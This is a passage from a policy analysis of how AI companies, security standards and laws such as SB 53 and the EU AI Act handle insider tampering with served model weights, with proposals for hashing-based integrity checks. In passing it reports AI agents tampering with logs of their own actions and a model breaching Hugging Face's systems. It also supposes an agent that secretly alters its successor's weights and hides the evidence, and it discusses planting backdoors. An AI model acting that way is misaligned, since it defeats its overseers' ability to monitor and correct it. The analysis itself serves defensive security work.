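Outside checks could also make a model easier to steal. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list model theft, model manipulation, stolen credentials and access that outlasts the evaluation among the risks. They recommend giving evaluators the least access they need, for a limited time, and making both developer and evaluator responsible for security. An outside checker who only compares digests doesn't need access to read or change the weights.

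The reference copy is harder to justify because it gives thieves another complete set of weights to steal. The digests and the Merkle tree would reveal any change to the files without it, but the company needs the full copy to restore the original weights, subtract them from a suspect copy or recheck users' answers. A better compromise is to encrypt the copy and split the decryption key among several holders, so that stealing it takes as many corrupt people as approving a false release.

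## What do company frameworks, security standards and laws require?

Company frameworks and AI laws deal mainly with theft of weights. Some also cover unauthorized modification, but none described here explicitly requires a company to show that the weights it serves match the ones that were audited. California's SB 53 mentions changes by insiders but lets each company decide what protection to offer.

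A rule could require a company to publish whether it hashes the model weights it serves, to hash them, or to prove to an outsider that the hashing works. For proof, the company might plant an altered copy while an auditor checks whether the system raises an alarm.

### What companies promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies that 12 companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, have published for managing severe risks from their most capable models. All the policies except that of the Korean company Naver cover the security of model weights. METR says these measures are meant to keep unauthorized actors from accessing the weights, with theft as the main concern.

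Measures like these also make it harder for an outsider to alter the weights. They do less to stop an insider whose job already gives them access.

Many of the policies also call for stronger security as a model approaches a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. This suits theft better than tampering, because the danger of a stolen model depends largely on what it can do. Lazarus put a backdoor in an 8-billion-weight model, which is far behind the frontier. If a model like that could run commands on thousands of companies' machines, one trigger could do a lot of damage.

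### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has unusually strong language on tampering. Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, covers models that could help a well-resourced team develop new biological or chemical weapons. It recommends that developers of such models make a strong case that attackers are unlikely to cause a catastrophe using "stolen or modified model weights". For models that could automate the work of top research teams, the policy recommends that even insiders with "maximal levels of access" gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. It says this requires planning for unauthorized changes to models, and it recommends controls that apply to everyone up to the chief executive.

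These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. It promises to delay its own models only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over every competitor, and the delay would last until it can make a similar case. Its unconditional plan for models that automate research includes work on stronger security and AI monitoring of development records. The plan mentions insiders but not altered weights.

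In the policy's change log, Anthropic also explains why, in May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by the security standard it then applied to its most capable models. It was mainly concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons. It thought they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft, and that the few employees capable of theft added little to the risk. This argument is reasonable for theft but doesn't apply to tampering, because a single employee who alters the served weights can affect every user.

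Anthropic's (2026) page of policy updates still lists the controls it planned in October 2024, which also treated software and weights differently. To protect the integrity of its software, Anthropic planned to require records of where packages came from and to let only approved programs run on employees' computers. For the weights, it planned temporary permissions and approval by more than one person, to reduce the risk of "exfiltration". It also planned to use fake weights as bait for thieves, but an insider who wants to change the real model has no reason to touch the fake ones.

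Anthropic has since paid more attention to modification. Its *Previous goals* (2026) explains that the company built its prototype for checking which weights produced an output because it thought very sophisticated attackers might one day modify its models after training, either to sabotage its work or to make the models serve the attackers' goals. Its list of candidate projects also included a study of using confidential computing throughout a model's development, and a trial in which staff would use models only through an interface, without access to the raw weights. It chose neither for its first round of projects, although the trial in particular would be directly relevant to insiders.

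In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) reports that it has broadly achieved its goal for the prototype. It now calls the technique "inference verification" because it thinks there are several ways to show that the model's output is genuine. The summaries of its current goals give no date for extending the prototype to all its models, but they include a broad effort to harden its systems against attempts to compromise weights or training, with a target date of July 2027. The policy describes roadmap goals as public targets rather than hard commitments.

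Anthropic also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It must report any noteworthy differences that later arise between its safeguards and the ones it described. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the safeguards work. The policy therefore commits Anthropic to versions of the duties to publish and adopt, but only a weak version of the duty to prove, all of them self-imposed.

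Anthropic's *Frontier Compliance Framework* is the relevant document for SB 53, the California law. Anthropic has said that this framework covers its legal obligations, including how it protects weights, while its *Responsible Scaling Policy* remains voluntary. Failing to follow the policy's recommendations on tampering would not in itself break the law.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's compliance document for California's law and the EU's code of practice. According to the framework, OpenAI protects weights with encryption, continuous monitoring, approval by several people and detailed logs. It also screens and trains its staff, and monitors for unusual activity that could reveal an insider. The framework lists integrity among its security aims, but it doesn't mention altered weights or comparing the served weights with the approved version.

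OpenAI supports these promises with penetration tests (authorized attempts to break in) and outside audits, including SOC 2 Type II. A SOC 2 Type II audit examines whether a company's stated controls operated properly over several months. If none of those controls compares digests of the served weights, a clean audit does not show whether anyone has changed them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's broader policy on severe risks, says that OpenAI's security should protect against "external and internal adversaries". It also covers harm from a model that an adversary has subverted. It suggests recording everything an AI agent does in a database that nobody can edit, which would have been useful in July 2026, when agents tried to tamper with the logs of their own actions. But OpenAI presents its safeguards as examples and doesn't promise to use them for every release.

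The framework also leaves a lot of power with executives. OpenAI's leadership appoints the safety advisory group and can make decisions without it, although the board may reverse those decisions. The framework therefore wouldn't stop an executive from approving an altered model unless the board found out.

The *Preparedness Framework* described here is the April 2025 version. OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026 after one of the company's unreleased models breached Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

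The table shows the operative words in the documents. "Not mentioned" means that the document doesn't address the subject explicitly.

| Document | Theft | Modification | Insiders | Checking the served model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, advice to the industry | "theft of model weights" | "modified model weights" | "malicious employees and other insiders" | Not mentioned |
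| Anthropic, same policy, the company's own plan | General security controls | Not mentioned | "concerning behavior by insiders" | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic, *Frontier Safety Roadmap* | "theft" | "sabotage and/or manipulation" | "both human and AI" | Prototype running on production systems |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | "unauthorized access, disclosure, or compromise" | Only as "integrity" | "Insider threats" | Not mentioned |

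### RAND's five security levels

Anthropic's recommendations refer to a scale from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND identified 38 ways to attack an AI company and defined five security levels, as Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* explains. Each level is named for the strongest attackers that the company's security should be able to stop:

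| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | The most cyber-capable institutions, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The same institutions, when the target is a top priority |

Insiders first appear at SL3, but an employee working for a foreign intelligence service could be part of an SL4 or SL5 operation.

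The subtitle of RAND's report describes the problem as "theft and misuse". Some protections against theft, such as letting fewer people access the weights, also make tampering harder. Others help only against theft. An insider who could send only one gigabyte a day out of a data center would need about a year and a half to copy out the 570-gigabyte version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but the limit wouldn't make it harder to edit the weights in place.

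A company could therefore reach SL4 against theft while remaining much weaker against tampering. This makes a commitment to security "in line with SL4" ambiguous unless the company specifies which attack it means. Anthropic's recommendations are fairly clear on this because they mention modified weights as well as stolen ones.

### The SL5 standard and RAND's deployment guide

The SL5 Task Force, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, is developing a technical standard for SL5, the highest security level. It says its aims include preventing hostile states from manipulating advanced AI systems, so it is concerned with more than theft. It wants US laboratories to be able to reach SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. The institute says current best practice falls short of SL5, and laboratories will probably not reach it before AI can automate AI research.

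The standard's first revision, from 2026, focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and suitable hardware. Starting with these makes sense for a company that may need SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Hardware purchases also matter for integrity, because a company can't easily add attestation to accelerators that weren't designed for it. But hashing weights when a server loads them needs no new building, and a company that puts it off until the long projects finish would go without an inexpensive check in the meantime.

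RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* gives more immediate advice on deployment. It warns that altered weights can lead to poor performance or targeted attacks, and it suggests "version monitoring" as one way to protect them. It then lists six controls for model weights:

- Two restrict who may access the weights, one of them also requiring encryption.
- One keeps the weights on secure servers instead of local devices.
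- Three use encryption or other cryptographic techniques to protect the weights in storage, in transit or while they are being generated.

None of RAND's six controls calls for comparing the served weights with an approved digest. RAND also lists the threats that each control addresses, using catalogs that include one from OWASP, a nonprofit that classifies software security risks. RAND matches all six controls with model theft, but none with model poisoning, OWASP's separate entry for attackers who manipulate a model's parameters.

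Encryption is a weaker defense against tampering than the guide's wording suggests. Some forms of encryption hide data but don't show whether it has changed. Authenticated encryption adds a check value, so the software rejects altered data. But an insider who has the key can decrypt the weights, edit them and re-encrypt them with a valid check value. To catch that insider, the company needs a signature or reference digest that the insider can't replace.

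### Is there really no framework for integrity?

Banerjee and Aarne argue that RAND's work on theft has no equivalent for integrity. The documents above largely support them. Anthropic's policy calls for protection from modified weights but lists no controls, and most of the controls in RAND's deployment guide concern access.

Ordinary security standards fill part of the gap. OpenAI says its security practices align with NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalog of security controls. The catalog's SI-7 control calls for tools that detect unauthorized changes to software, firmware and information. Others cover separation of duties and the protection of audit logs. Together, these controls describe much of what a company would need to catch an insider.

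SI-7 lets each organization choose which software and information to check, so a company that lists only operating systems and configuration files can satisfy the control without ever hashing a checkpoint. The control calls for something like regular hashing of the served weights only if the company lists them. The standard also doesn't address problems specific to AI models, such as how to get a reference digest for a quantized copy or how to tell whether an adapter has changed the model's behavior.

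*Frontier AI Auditing* comes closer to an integrity scale, because its four assurance levels depend partly on evidence about the served model. But the levels grade what an outside auditor could conclude, and the paper doesn't specify which controls engineers should install.

A useful integrity scale would specify both the attacker and the time allowed for detection, which would make a company's claims easier to test than a promise to protect "integrity". At one level, a company might have to show that no single employee could keep altered weights in service for more than a day. At a higher level, it might have to show that no three employees, including executives, could do so for more than an hour without an outside monitor finding out.

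### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun training, a frontier model and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. The number of people who use a model does not affect whether it meets this definition.

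These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must describe how they secure "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This covers both tampering and theft, and is more explicit about tampering than OpenAI's framework.

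The law also requires a company to "write, implement, comply with" its framework. A company that writes that it hashes the weights on every server once an hour therefore has a legal duty to do so, while one that writes only that it uses appropriate access controls has promised much less. The law sets no minimum, so a specific promise carries more legal risk than a vague one.

A company can also change its promise without anyone's permission, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and explain the reason. It may redact details to protect its cybersecurity if it describes what it removed and keeps the full version for five years. Redaction is reasonable because publishing the exact schedule of integrity checks would help an insider avoid them, but the public may then be unable to tell a strong practice from a weak one.

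SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether a company follows its framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law gives companies a reason not to claim checks they don't run, but it doesn't require them to show that their checks would find a small edit.

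### Does "unreleased" cover a model that people already use?

SB 53 doesn't define "unreleased", so it's unclear whether the duty still covers a model's weights once the model goes on sale. This matters because most of the leading companies' best models are available through an app or programming interface, while the weights stay on the companies' own servers.

The wording somewhat supports the narrower reading, because another part of the law requires companies to publish a model's "release date" when they deploy it. If offering a model through an interface counts as releasing it, its weights might no longer be "unreleased".

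The broader reading seems better. "Unreleased" describes the weights, not the model, and a company that offers a model through an interface hasn't released its weights. The law uses "deploy" for making a model available to others, so lawmakers could have written "undeployed models" if they had wanted the duty to end at deployment. The duty also covers unauthorized transfer, which is a danger as long as the weights are secret.

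The law's purpose supports the same conclusion. An exception for published weights makes sense because a company can't stop people from copying or modifying weights that anyone can download. Extending the exception to secret weights in daily use would remove the duty when an altered copy could affect millions of people.

The broader reading is still uncertain. A company can avoid the question by writing its framework to cover all weights it hasn't published, including those on its serving machines. California could settle it by replacing "unreleased" with "not publicly available for download".

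### Which changes must a company report?

Under SB 53, companies must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. Unauthorized modification of a frontier model's weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The same condition applies to unauthorized access and theft.

Suppose an engineer plants a backdoor in a served model, and a routine hash check finds it an hour later. Other developers would want to know about this kind of attack, but the company probably has no duty to report it, because nobody was hurt. Even a backdoor that cost customers $900 million might not have to be reported. The law has a separate category for harm from catastrophic risks, but property damage counts only if it exceeds $1 billion in a single incident and the model's conduct fits one of the law's specified types.

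The outcome may differ if the insider is an AI agent. Another category covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this. The deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk, but nobody has to be injured. If an agent secretly altered its successor's weights and hid the evidence, the company might have to report it, even though the same edit by a human engineer would go unreported. A model that an insider had given a secret loyalty might also qualify if it deceived its developer in this way.

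When the duty applies, the company has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Both deadlines depend on discovery, so a company with poor detection will have fewer incidents to report.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without names or details that would harm security. The summaries may show whether anyone has reported tampering, but a year with no reports would be weak evidence that none occurred, because tampering has to be reported only if it causes injury.

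### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers revised it in 2026 to follow California's approach closely, requiring companies to publish a framework and follow it. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. The shorter deadline would help other companies look for the same attack sooner, but only if the law counts the attack as an incident and the targeted company has noticed it.

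The EU's AI Act goes further than California's law in one respect. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, regardless of what they have published. The European Commission has been able to enforce this with fines since August 2026.

The word "adequate" can be interpreted in many ways, so the EU also has a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show compliance in another way.

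Under the code's security chapter, companies should specify which attackers they are defending against, including insiders. Like most of the documents above, the chapter focuses mainly on unauthorized access, unauthorized release and theft. It is clearer than SB 53 about when protection can end. Companies must keep protecting a model's weights until they make them publicly available for download or securely delete them, so a model served only through an interface remains covered.

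The code also sets a five-day deadline for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, and gives theft of the weights as an example. Deliberate tampering with the served weights could reasonably count too, although a company might argue that an edit it caught before any harm was not serious enough.

### A proposal with a stronger reporting rule

*Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a set of legislative proposals from June 2026, recommends removing the injury condition. Companies would have to report any "unauthorized, deliberate, malicious modification" of a covered model's weights within 15 days. The 15 days would start when the company had enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred, so it couldn't wait until it was certain to report it. The proposal would also cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth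 of California's threshold, if the company exceeded certain revenue or spending limits.

The requirement for malice could still cause problems because, early in an investigation, a company may know that someone changed the weights without approval but not why. An insider can also claim that the change was a failed experiment. A simpler rule would require companies to report any unauthorized change that reached users and that they couldn't promptly explain as an accident.

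The proposal would also require companies to adopt a security program that covers the weights and the systems that serve them, and is robust to insiders. Companies would have to describe the program publicly in general terms, give a government agency the details on request, and certify every year that they followed their safety framework.

| Rule | Publish a practice | Adopt a practice | Prove that it works |
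|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, with redactions | Only what the company has published | No |
| EU AI Act and code | A summary, under the code | Yes, "adequate" cybersecurity | Partly, through reports to regulators |
| Anthropic's proposal | A general description | Yes, including against insiders | Partly, through penetration tests |

The proposed penetration tests come closest to requiring companies to prove that their protections work. Companies would have to test their defenses against insiders regularly and tell the agency what kinds of weaknesses they found and whether they had fixed them. But a company could comply by showing only that an employee couldn't copy the weights. The rule would address tampering better if it also required unannounced tests with altered weights.
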